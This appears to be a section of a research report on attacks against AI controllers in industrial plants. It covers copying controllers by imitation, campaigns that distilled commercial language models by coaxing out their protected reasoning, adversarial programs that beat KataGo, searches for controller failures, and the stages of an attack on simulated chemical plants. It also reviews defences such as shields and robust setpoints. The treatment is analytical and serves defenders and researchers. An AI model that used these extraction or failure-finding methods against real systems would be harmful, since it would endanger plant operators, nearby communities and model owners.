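The pendulum's controller has 11 parameters. A grid with two values for each has 2,048 points, and a grid with ten values for each has 100 billion. Each added parameter multiplies the total by the number of values tried. A network with four inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons is small by current standards, but it has about 4,600 parameters, and even a two-value grid would have a number of points nearly 1,400 digits long. Sajid and colleagues describe the car's network as having 13 neurons in each layer. That would give it more than 200 parameters, too many for a full grid, so they may mean 13 parameters in total. Either way, nobody could run the offline phase in this form on a controller of practical size.

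The attacker in the study also sees the car's complete state, because the record contains its position and speed. Inside a distillation tower, temperature and composition vary from bottom to top, and the instruments measure only some of this variation. The controllers in the study also have no memory, so the same state always produces the same action. A practical controller that keeps track of accumulated error can open a valve to 40 per cent on one day and 50 per cent on another with identical readings. The online phase would then reject the correct candidate, because it compares one reading with one action. An output limit could have the same effect, because when it replaces the network's output with a permitted value, the log shows an action that the network did not produce.

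The guarantee holds only if training continued until the score stopped improving, and engineers often stop once a controller is good enough. It also depends on the reward function, which companies have little reason to publish. An outsider could guess that the Yokkaichi controller was rewarded for a steady level, good product and low steam use, but not how much weight each was given, and different weights would produce different optima.

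An outsider with a plant's logs and simulator would probably skip the grid and train an imitation directly. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers two such methods. Chen and colleagues showed that extracting such a controller is mathematically equivalent to imitation learning, the usual way of training a model to do what an expert does, and produced close replicas from outward behaviour alone. Zhuang and colleagues reproduced controllers through queries, with a method called Stealthy Imitation. Both methods avoid the rapid growth in the grid's size. Unlike the grid, however, they give no guarantee about unvisited states, and a person looking for rare failures would want that guarantee most.

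According to the same survey, extraction attacks on reinforcement learning "remain limited" compared with those on other models, partly because these systems typically reveal only discrete actions, such as "left" or "right", and a copier learns little from each one. That fits game-playing programs better than plants. A controller that sets valves to a percentage, like the tank's, reveals a number at every step, so discrete actions are probably less of an obstacle in industry than the survey implies, and the shortage of varied observations is a bigger one.

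### Copying of commercial models

Language models are the clearest case of copying by query outside the laboratory. Their size once seemed to protect them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argued that only a handful of companies could build a substitute for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It added that any company that did so would be easy to trace, and that such companies usually had other priorities.

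By 2026, several AI developers were reporting that other companies had made it a priority to copy models from their outputs. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but they object to people distilling somebody else's model against the terms of service. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 150,000 exchanges with the company's Claude models by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

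Reported extraction campaigns have grown larger. In a letter to two American senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy customer could match. The campaigns stand out only when someone compares accounts and finds the same narrow type of request repeated tens of thousands of times. Google reported in September that some coordinated campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*.

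OpenAI traced one campaign back to the first week of July. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. They manipulated their exchanges with the models to bring out the protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model works through before it answers. These steps are valuable to a copier because they contain information that the answer leaves out. In an OpenAI study summarised in ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it. Ten years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had similarly found, with probabilities and labels, that a copy is better when the model shows more with each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that newer safeguards have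 since cut the yield of such campaigns sharply.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that say they were copied, and they compete with those they accuse. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers are themselves widely accused of using other people's data without permission. Alibaba had not responded when Reuters published its report. In September the American government took the companies' side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, and this conflicts with R1's release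 early that year. The claim that large-scale copying takes place is well supported, since Google described the same practice without naming any company, but it is much less certain how much of a rival's ability comes from copying.

For a plant, the copiers' motive matters more than the scale of their campaigns. They wanted a cheaper product of their own. Google attributed the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers, and observed no direct attacks on its most advanced models in 2025 from the government-backed groups it tracks. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that people will copy a model through its ordinary interface for profit, but not that anyone has copied one to attack the equipment it runs.

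The two purposes also call for different copies. A competitor needs only a copy that does the job as well as the original. For the tank, any rule that keeps the level near 1 m will do, even one with quite different values of a and b. Someone looking for failure points needs a copy that fails where the original fails, but a model can learn another model's skills without picking up all of its mistakes.

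A plant controller is harder to reach than a public chatbot but much smaller. Many controllers have no interface that an outsider could query, though one that a vendor runs as a cloud service might. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises every organisation that offers a model this way to monitor requests for signs of extraction. With language models, the most visible sign is a large number of queries. That sign may never appear with a small industrial model, because building a usable substitute can take hundreds of queries instead of millions.

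## Finding failures on a copy: the Go program KataGo and learned controllers

Someone with a copy of a controller and its process can look for failures by applying a disturbance, seeing what happens and trying another. The search has a simple general form:

among the allowed disturbances, find the one whose trajectory has the smallest margin

The trajectory is everything the system does during one run. The margin is how far the system stays from a limit at its closest approach, and it becomes negative if the system crosses the limit. For the water tank, whose safety system cuts off the heat at 85 °C,

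margin = 85 − highest temperature in the run

A run that peaks at 72 degrees has a margin of 13, and a run that peaks at 86 has a margin of −1. A plain pass or fail would give the searcher nothing to work with until the first failure. The margin shows which disturbances brought the tank closer to the limit, so the searcher can continue in that direction.

Engineers run the same search before they put a controller into service. They call it falsification, because it looks for a counterexample to the claim that the system always meets its requirements. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) explain in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* that mathematical proof worked only for the simpler kinds of neural network in a control loop at the time, so engineers had to test the others. Testing can't prove the claim, even after a thousand runs without a failure,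 but engineers can retrain the network on any counterexamples they find.

Engineers and attackers searching for a controller's failures differ mainly in which disturbances they consider. An engineer considers any that weather, raw materials or worn equipment might cause. An attacker can cause only some of these, but might combine them in ways that almost never happen by chance, so the attacker's search can find failures that the engineer's missed.

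### Beating KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Researchers froze a copy of KataGo so it could not learn from its losses, then trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could query the copy's network on any position but could not see its parameters. An ordinary Go program plans ahead by assuming that its opponent plays the way it does, whereas the adversary used the copy's network to predict the copy's moves. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so it practised first on early, weak versions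 of KataGo and then on stronger ones that searched further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. After a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

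Wang and colleagues then repeated the search against the patched program and found an unrelated failure. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack also works on KataGo without the patch, however long the program searches:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
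| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and with ten million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo, which is a lot, but losing practice games had no consequences.

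KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose, then collapsed just before the end, often one move before it lost the ring. A plant that relied on a drop in its AI's confidence to warn of failure might get equally little notice.

### Other programs, other versions

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it should almost never beat such programs, and even these few wins suggest that they share KataGo's weakness.

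A person transferred the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games, learned the idea behind them and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also beat Leela Zero. Others have since used the attack on several more programs. The idea of the ring applied to many opponents, even though the adversary's habits were fitted to one. An outsider who understood why one plant's controller failed could probably adapt the failure to a similar plant more easily than someone who had only a list of bad inputs.

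Attacks did not always transfer between versions of KataGo itself. An adversary trained against an early version did badly against later ones, so tests on an old copy can give a wrong picture of the program now in use.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest version, even when that version searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. Using a slightly different ring, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

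Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this repair and two others. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the finished program:

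| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Cyclic, by the final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
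| The same | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing.

Every defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had already met. Finding these attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them once they were known and unchanging. But most of the successful new attacks used rings again, with a different size or different stones inside. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the project, KataGo's developer agreed that two of the attacks with new names were still cyclic.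 KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, whereas a human who has understood one ring can defend against the others about as easily.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but its win rate levelled off at 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096. The original attack had carried over easily to longer searches. A plant's owner can therefore expect retraining to make an outsider's list of failures largely obsolete if the outsider has only the old copy. An outsider who obtains the new version as well can search it for failures again. Delaying an update is also risky because adversaries from later rounds could usually beat earlier versions of KataGo too.

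Go should be an easy setting in which to defend an AI against attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and that the defender is already superhuman. In other ways, a plant is harder to attack. A Go opponent gets every second move, while an outsider must first find a way to influence the plant. Plants can also have independent shutdown systems, which a Go program lacks.

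### Newer evidence on patching

Similar results have since appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent and cut successes at the network's weakest point by 96 per cent. A new attacker, trained against the repaired network, then found a different weak point. The network's accuracy on ordinary data also fell from about 96 to 94.5 per cent, which means over a third more mistakes. An owner would have to weigh those extra mistakes against the risk of an attack.

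*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker who removes some of an agent's options at chosen moments, mostly in simplified forms of poker. Extended training did not help the agents recover, and the attack also worked on other agents. This problem is harder than KataGo's because a player cannot learn to use a missing option. The paper proposes designing agents that keep alternatives open at the most important decisions. Carefully chosen removals were 2.2 times as effective as random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. If this pattern holds for larger systems, random testing will increasingly underestimate a skilled attacker as systems grow.

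The most encouraging result comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, using prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads. The defenders' resistance to attacks rose almost continuously on tests held out of training, and they improved fastest and ended up strongest when their attackers were learning too. KataGo's nine rounds had the same basic design, so the scale or variety of the attacks may explain the difference. *GPT-Red* reports that attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and that training against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse. But good results on held-out tests are weaker evidence than withstanding a new attacker trained against the finished model, and KataGo's defences failed only against new attackers of this kind.

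Searches that need less computation would also help defenders, since the computation needed to find attacks limited how many rounds Tseng and colleagues could run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an adversary. An outsider with a copy could use the same method, but only the owner can use the results to repair the original.

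### A controller that random testing passed

Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran their falsification search on a simulated steam condenser, which cools steam until it turns back into water. The controller was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The steam flow could vary by only 0.25 per cent above or below its normal value. The pressure had to stay within a narrow band for the last five seconds of a 35-second run.

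They compared random sampling with simulated annealing, a random search that mostly keeps improvements but sometimes accepts a worse result in order to explore. They then added a guided step to both methods, which calculates from the model how to change the steam flow so that the margin shrinks.

| Search method | Searches that found a violation | Average simulations per search |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
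| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with guidance | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with guidance | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Random sampling ran about 30,000 simulations without finding a violation, so a test report based on them would have shown no failures. Guided search alone also failed from three different starting points. Each time, it reduced the margin almost to zero and got stuck, so it needed random search to find a better place to start.

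On average, the pressure left the band by less than half a per cent of the band's width, which fails to meet a specification but is nothing like an accident. The experiment shows how much better a guided search is at finding failures, but not that the failures were dangerous. The guided step also needs a model of the whole loop that software can analyse. An outsider with only a plant's logs would have to build that model first, while a stolen simulator might supply it at once.

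### Shields

If retraining leaves some failures in place, a plant can add a safeguard between the controller and the process to step in when a failure is near. The fixed output limits at Yokkaichi do this with rules that engineers wrote. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned shield. It has a detector, which classifies the system's current state as safe or unsafe, and a backup controller, which takes over whenever the detector reports an unsafe state. The shield leaves the original controller unchanged, so it could protect a product whose supplier does not let customers retrain it.

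Xiong and colleagues needed examples of failure to train the detector, so they took normal runs of simulated robots, vehicles and an F-16 fighter, shifted the state slightly and looked for shifts that led to a fall or another breach of safety limits. Random shifts made the F-16's controller fail in 0.01 per cent of trials, and a guided search raised this to 2.6 per cent.

The shield prevented between 82.6 and 100 per cent of the failures, depending on the system, and changed performance by only about 6 per cent on average. Xiong and colleagues then searched for new attacks on the shielded controllers. For the F-16, this search found 97 per cent fewer unsafe states than it had without the shield. For one controller of a simulated one-legged robot, it found only 28 per cent fewer, although the shield had stopped 97.8 per cent of the original attacks. Testing that shield only on the attacks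 used to build it would therefore have overstated its protection.

Xiong and colleagues offer no guarantee of safety, partly because the detector learns only from known attacks. Making the detector more cautious doesn't always help either. On several of the simulated systems, intervening too often made failure more likely, because the backup controller had learned to rescue the original and could not run the system well by itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the more traditional shield, with hard-coded constraints, as suited to uncertainties that engineers know about and can easily measure. For a chemical plant, it seems sensible to use fixed rules for the known hazards and add a learned shield to them.

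### Setpoints away from the edge

Another approach is to assume the controller will sometimes be wrong and run the process where its errors do less harm. For example, a garden fountain looks better the higher its jet, until at pump setting 10 the water misses the basin and the fountain runs dry. The pump is old and drifts by up to one setting either way.

| Pump setting | Score if the pump holds steady | Worst score if it drifts |
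|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 60 |
| 8 | 78 | 70 |
| 9 | 80 | 0 |

Setting 8 is a better choice than setting 9, because it avoids a collapse and gives up only two points in theory. Setting 7 is also safe, but it gives up more than necessary.

*ARRTOC* (Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz, 2023) applies this reasoning to chemical processes. Its algorithm, also called ARRTOC, chooses the setpoint with the best worst-case result over all deviations up to a size the engineer specifies. It uses mathematics from research on adversarial inputs to neural networks and treats ordinary noise and disturbances as if an opponent had chosen them.

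One of their simulations was of a bioreactor, a vessel in which microorganisms make a product. It is most productive close to wash-out, a sudden loss of the microorganisms that can take days or weeks to put right. All ten simulated runs at the setpoint with the highest predicted output ended in wash-out. None did at the robust setpoint, where the predicted output was only about 2 per cent lower. The usual rule of thumb, stepping back from the optimum by the largest expected deviation, also prevented wash-out, but the robust setpoint produced 10 per cent more. In some of their other cases, the algorithm improved the plant's objective, such as profit, by as much as 50 per cent compared with ignoring the controllers' errors.

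This protection does not require listing attacks in advance, and it still works if an outsider knows about the failure point, because the process now runs further from it. But it covers only deviations up to the specified size. Ahmed and colleagues set that size from the errors their controllers normally made in simulation, and an attacker may be able to cause larger ones. A larger allowance reduces output during normal operation. The method also depends on a model that correctly locates the failure point.

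### When an attack fails on the original

The small errors of an imitated controller can add up. Suppose that its action differs from the original's by at most 0.04 at each step, the tolerance that Sajid and colleagues set for their pendulum. Assume also that an error in the action enters the state one for one, so that an action wrong by 0.04 moves the state by 0.04. The loop then multiplies whatever error is left from earlier steps by a fixed factor:

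new error ≤ factor × old error + 0.04

With a factor of 0.9, old errors shrink at each step, and the total always stays below 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.4. With a factor of 1.1, old errors grow, and after 20 steps the total can reach 0.04 × (1.1²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1, or about 2.3.

| Steps | Largest error, factor 0.9 | Largest error, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 2.29 |
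| 50 | just under 0.40 | 46.6 |

These figures are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and a real valve would reach the end of its travel long before the error reached 46.6. If an action wrong by 0.04 moved the state by only 0.02, every figure would halve.

Whether an attack transfers depends on how this error compares with the margin by which the copy crosses a limit. If the copy crosses by 0.5 and the error is at most 0.4, the original crosses too, by at least 0.1. If the copy crosses by only 0.002, with the same error, the original may cross the limit or stay well within it. Violations as slight as the condenser's could therefore easily fail to occur on the real equipment.

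A working control loop normally shrinks errors near its usual operating point. In unusual states, where an imitation is already least accurate, the factor may rise above 1. This is less reassuring for the defender than it might seem, because an attacker doesn't always need an accurate prediction, just as anyone can tell that a pencil balanced on its tip will fall without knowing in which direction.

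Errors in the copy of the process add to those in the copy of the controller. If the simulator is wrong by another 0.02 at each step, the limit for the stable loop rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Schott and colleagues describe the difference between simulation and reality as a persistent problem in training controllers on simulators. An outsider who searches for failures on a simulator has the same problem, and can't test the result on the plant without risking discovery.

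Xiong and colleagues measured how often failures carried over between controllers that different algorithms had trained for the same simulated robot. On the one-legged robot, 98 per cent of the states that made one controller fail also defeated another, but only 13 per cent carried over in the opposite direction. On a four-legged robot, the failures found on one controller defeated each of the others more than 78 per cent of the time. Some shared failures probably have little to do with the controllers, since a robot that is already tipping over may fall whatever its controller does. In a plant, such failures would come from the process and its equipment, so retraining the AI would not remove them, and an outsider could find them with a good simulator and no copy of the controller.

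## Simulated chemical plants as stand-ins for real ones

Stealing a plant's own simulator is difficult, but anyone can download a simulated chemical plant. Control engineers published two, the Tennessee Eastman process and the vinyl acetate process, for control research, and security researchers later used both to study attacks. Neither matches a particular working plant in detail, so an attacker who practised on one would still have a lot to learn about the target, though researchers disagree about how much.

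### The two simulators

In the early 1990s, university researchers who designed control methods had few realistic plants to test them on. Downs and Vogel (1993) gave them a simulated one in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*. They hoped it would help the field develop and asked to hear how people used it.

The simulated plant turns four reactants into two liquid products. A reactor makes the products, a condenser cools them, a separator and a stripping column remove unreacted material, and a compressor sends the leftover gas back to the reactor. This recycling makes the plant hard to control because a disturbance that leaves the reactor can return later. The reaction also gives off heat, and the process becomes unstable without a working controller.

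Vinyl acetate is a raw material for paints and glues. The engineers who designed the vinyl acetate problem built it in software that belonged to the chemical company DuPont, which outsiders could not use. Other researchers later rebuilt it for Matlab, a widely used mathematics program. Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking the pocket book*, compared the two simulators:

| | Tennessee Eastman | Vinyl acetate |
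|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Unnamed, labelled with letters | Real |
| Sections of the plant | 5 | 10 |
| Numbers needed to describe its state | 50 | 246 |
| Measurements | 41 | 43 |
| Valves and other settings a controller can move | 12 | 26 |
| Built-in disturbances | 20 | 5 |
| Literature on the chemistry | None | Extensive |

Krotofil and Isakov adapted both simulators for security experiments and released them for free as the Damn Vulnerable Chemical Process. The original Tennessee Eastman program gave identical results on every run, which made it easy to compare two controllers but impossible to estimate how often an attack would work, so they added random variation. They also made the control in the vinyl acetate program more stable and corrected several programming mistakes, though the program had been available to researchers for about a decade. An outsider who wrote a simulator of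 somebody else's plant would probably make mistakes too.

### From break-in to damage

Krotofil and colleagues used the vinyl acetate plant to study an attacker who wants to cost a company money over a long period without the company realising it is under attack. They divide the attack into five stages, some of which the attacker may have to repeat.

The first is access, which means getting into the plant's network, much as an attacker would hack any other network. Krotofil and colleagues write that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system," contrary to the common assumption that an attacker with access can do anything. Even if every command gets through, the physics of the process and its safety equipment may prevent the result the attacker wants.

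In the discovery stage, the attacker works out how the plant is laid out and what each part does. Knowing the chemistry is not enough, because ten engineers each asked to design a talcum powder plant might choose different pumps, pipe sizes and control loops, and so produce ten different plants. An attacker who skipped this stage and tried to overheat a tank would probably only set off the emergency shutdown and the relief valves.

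In the next stage, control, the attacker learns how the plant responds over time. Most adjustments also affect something else in the plant. Heating a closed vessel, for example, usually raises its pressure. An attacker can work out some of these side effects from documents, but no diagram shows exactly how long a disturbance takes to travel down a particular pipe. The attacker has to measure that on the running plant, which gives the staff a good chance to notice.

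The attacker then has to decide what damage to aim for. When a group of engineers were asked how they would attack a cookie factory, they all suggested variations on too much salt. People who know a process apparently think of spoiling the product before breaking the equipment. For some products, a slight loss of quality is expensive. Krotofil and colleagues put the relative price of paracetamol at 1 for 98 per cent purity, 5 for 99 per cent and 8,205 for 100 per cent. The last price comes from a laboratory supplier and probably has little to do with the price of tablets. But the price rises fivefold even between 98 and 99 per cent, so a simulator that got the purity wrong by one percentage point would be no use for predicting the loss.

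In the cleanup stage, the attacker tries to keep the company from tracing the loss to an attack. This is harder in a plant than in an office network, where deleting the logs may be enough, because plant staff will notice missing or spoiled product whatever the computers have recorded.

Krotofil and colleagues call discovery the most difficult and time-consuming stage. In the discovery and control stages, attackers learn how the plant behaves, which requires engineering expertise that few hackers have. Unlike an intruder, the researchers could read any value in the simulated plant and start again after a mistake, so the same attack on a real plant would probably be harder than their study suggests.

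### How much an attacker has to know

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, looked more closely at discovery. They used a small test plant with tanks, valves and a pump, run by the same makes of equipment that real utilities use, and examined what each source of information would tell an intruder. None gave a complete picture, and the gaps were different in each:

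| Source | What it shows | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Controller program | The rules that run the equipment | Which valve or pump each address in the program refers to |
| Operator screens | The plant as its operators see it, and what they can change | Steps the controller carries out by itself |
| Historian, the database of past measurements | How the plant normally behaves | Conditions that have never occurred |
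| Network traffic | Which devices exchange data | What the data mean physically |
| Piping and instrumentation diagram | How vessels, pipes and instruments connect | How quickly the plant responds |

The controller program shows why an attacker has to combine sources. The version on an engineer's computer may have comments that explain which valve each line operates. The version stored in the controller may have only memory addresses, which can't be matched to equipment without another source.

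Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to repeat this work for each facility. Two water treatment works may do the same job but differ in scale, equipment, settings and the age of their components. A company can therefore make an attack much harder by protecting even one of the attacker's sources of information, such as the list that matches addresses to physical devices. Searching for this information can also create enough activity for defenders to detect.

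Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) challenged this view in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*. They asked whether an attacker could succeed with only an outline of how information flows through a plant, without its operating values or a simulator. They tested this on two versions of the Tennessee Eastman process with different control designs, in 748 simulated runs totalling about two and a half years of operation. They report that the outline was enough to choose an attack that quickly shut the plant down at the first attempt, and conclude that attacks are easier to prepare than researchers had thought.

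Their own figures are less clear-cut. For one of the control designs, the attacker had to pick one of the three fastest options out of ten, which a blind guess achieves 30 per cent of the time. With the outline, the chance was 67 per cent in most of the tests but only 33 per cent in one group. Even in that group, the outline helped the attacker avoid options that would never have caused a shutdown. All 748 runs also took place on two versions of a single plant, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

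The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different attackers. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues assume that the attacker can already interfere with the plant, and they count an emergency shutdown as success. A shutdown is expensive, but safety equipment is supposed to cause one when something goes wrong. Green and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to produce a particular physical effect without being noticed. Krotofil made a similar distinction in a 2014 public talk in Hamburg. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Damn Vulnerable Chemical Process* (2014), she explained why it is so hard to produce a chosen outcome, and mentioned in passing that disruption or economic damage may be much easier. Limited knowledge may therefore be enough to stop a plant, but there is little evidence that it is enough to damage one in a planned way.

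### Learning a process from its records

An attacker might speed up discovery by training a machine-learning model on a plant's records. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Cary and Cebul argue that such models would reduce failed attacks by advanced groups, which could rehearse on the model first, but would not help unskilled attackers. An attacker would still have to steal the records, write software for proprietary equipment and get it to the right place in the network.

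Cary and Cebul's main example is an experiment on a water treatment plant built for research. Researchers trained a model of the plant using only data from its historian. A second program then tried combinations of settings on the model and found 27 different attacks that made a tank overflow. Further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the physical plant. However, Cary and Cebul point out that this plant had none of the offline mechanical protections that might have limited or prevented the effect.

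Collecting the data is risky too. Cary and Cebul mention a report that Havex, malware that gathers information about industrial networks, was discovered in 2014 because it had accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. They advise plants to protect the historian better, since an attacker would train a model on its contents.

Later developments support the first half of the CSET argument. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, controllers trained on simulators later ran real equipment, so a good model of a process can stand in for the plant for some purposes. But the plants' owners cooperated in that work, and an attacker with only stolen records would have less information for building a model.

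The other half of the claim, that unskilled attackers gain nothing, looks weaker than it did in 2020. If Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues are right, someone who only wants to shut a plant down may not need a model of the process. Language models can also now supply some of the programming skill and process knowledge that Cary and Cebul expected unskilled attackers to lack. Neither point is conclusive. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to give the same learned model to groups of different skill levels and compare how much each improved.

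### Should such simulators be public?

Anyone can practise on a public simulator without stealing the data that a learned model requires. Krotofil and colleagues write that the literature on vinyl acetate production makes it possible to design targeted attacks, and their version of the simulator includes a menu for setting up attacks. The blog Chemical Facility Security News remarked drily that the internet had let its author watch someone teach security professionals how to attack a chemical plant, but it praised the talk for explaining the difficulties.

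The main argument for publishing is that defenders can't experiment on a plant while it is making chemicals. *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* (Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer, 2015) describes how NIST chose the Tennessee Eastman process for a facility to test how security measures affect control. For example, a firewall that inspects every message may delay measurements, and a controller that receives them late may control the process badly. The process was suitable because it is well understood, reusable code was available, and it becomes unstable without control, so an attack on it could represent a real risk to people and the environment. Candell and colleagues intended to open the facility to universities, government and industry.

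Defenders can also use a simulator to find out which measurements matter most to safety, so that staff can watch those more closely, or to test new defences. One is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds small random movements to a valve and checks that the sensors register their effect. In the water tank, it might open the heating valve slightly more or less than the formula requires, at unpredictable moments. If the thermometer shows no trace of these movements, its readings are probably not genuine. The movements must be large enough to detect but small enough not to disturb the process, and designers can use a simulator to look for a suitable size.

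Teachers also use the simulators. *A novel use for an old problem* (Udugama, Gernaey and colleagues, 2020) presents the Tennessee Eastman process as a way to teach plant design, operation and control together, three subjects that universities and even commercial projects mostly keep separate.

Another argument for publishing is that results from a generic simulated plant are of little use for attacking a real one. Nobody operates the plant that Downs and Vogel published, with its unnamed chemicals, and a real vinyl acetate plant has its own equipment, tuning and wear. A defence that works on a generic plant may also fail on a real one, but defenders can check, because they have their own plant's documents and staff, and permission to run tests during a shutdown. An attacker would have to obtain the same information secretly, so the same general result is more useful to a defender.

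The argument is less convincing for skills. Krotofil and colleagues recommend their simulators for security training, but attackers can train on them too. Someone who has never seen a chemical plant could use them to learn how a change in one vessel affects the next, which is part of the expertise that hackers usually lack. Withdrawing the simulators now would do little to prevent this, since copies have circulated for many years. The attack menus are harder to justify than the simulators, but Krotofil and colleagues say that a user can add an attack to the model with a few lines of code, so leaving the menus out would not have delayed a competent programmer for long.

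Information about particular plants is probably the greater danger. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues say that piping and instrumentation diagrams are publicly available for many industrial systems, and recommend keeping them secret. A diagram of a real plant could save an attacker work that practice on a generic plant would not.

### What a result needs in order to carry over

Differences between a simulator and a real plant can change both when something happens and whether it happens at all. Take a simple model of a bath that holds 180 litres and fills at 12 litres a minute with the plug in. The model has no overflow pipe, and three real baths of the same size differ from it in these ways:

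| Bath | Time until it spills |
|---|---|
| The model | 15 minutes |
| Limescale has reduced the flow from the tap to 9 litres a minute | 20 minutes |
| An overflow pipe at the 150-litre mark can carry away 14 litres a minute | Never |
| The same pipe, partly blocked, carries away only 7 litres a minute | 18.5 minutes |

After 18 minutes, there would be water on the floor in the model but not in the real bathroom. The model's builder could have learned about the overflow pipe from a catalogue, but would have had to visit the bathroom to discover the limescale and the blockage.

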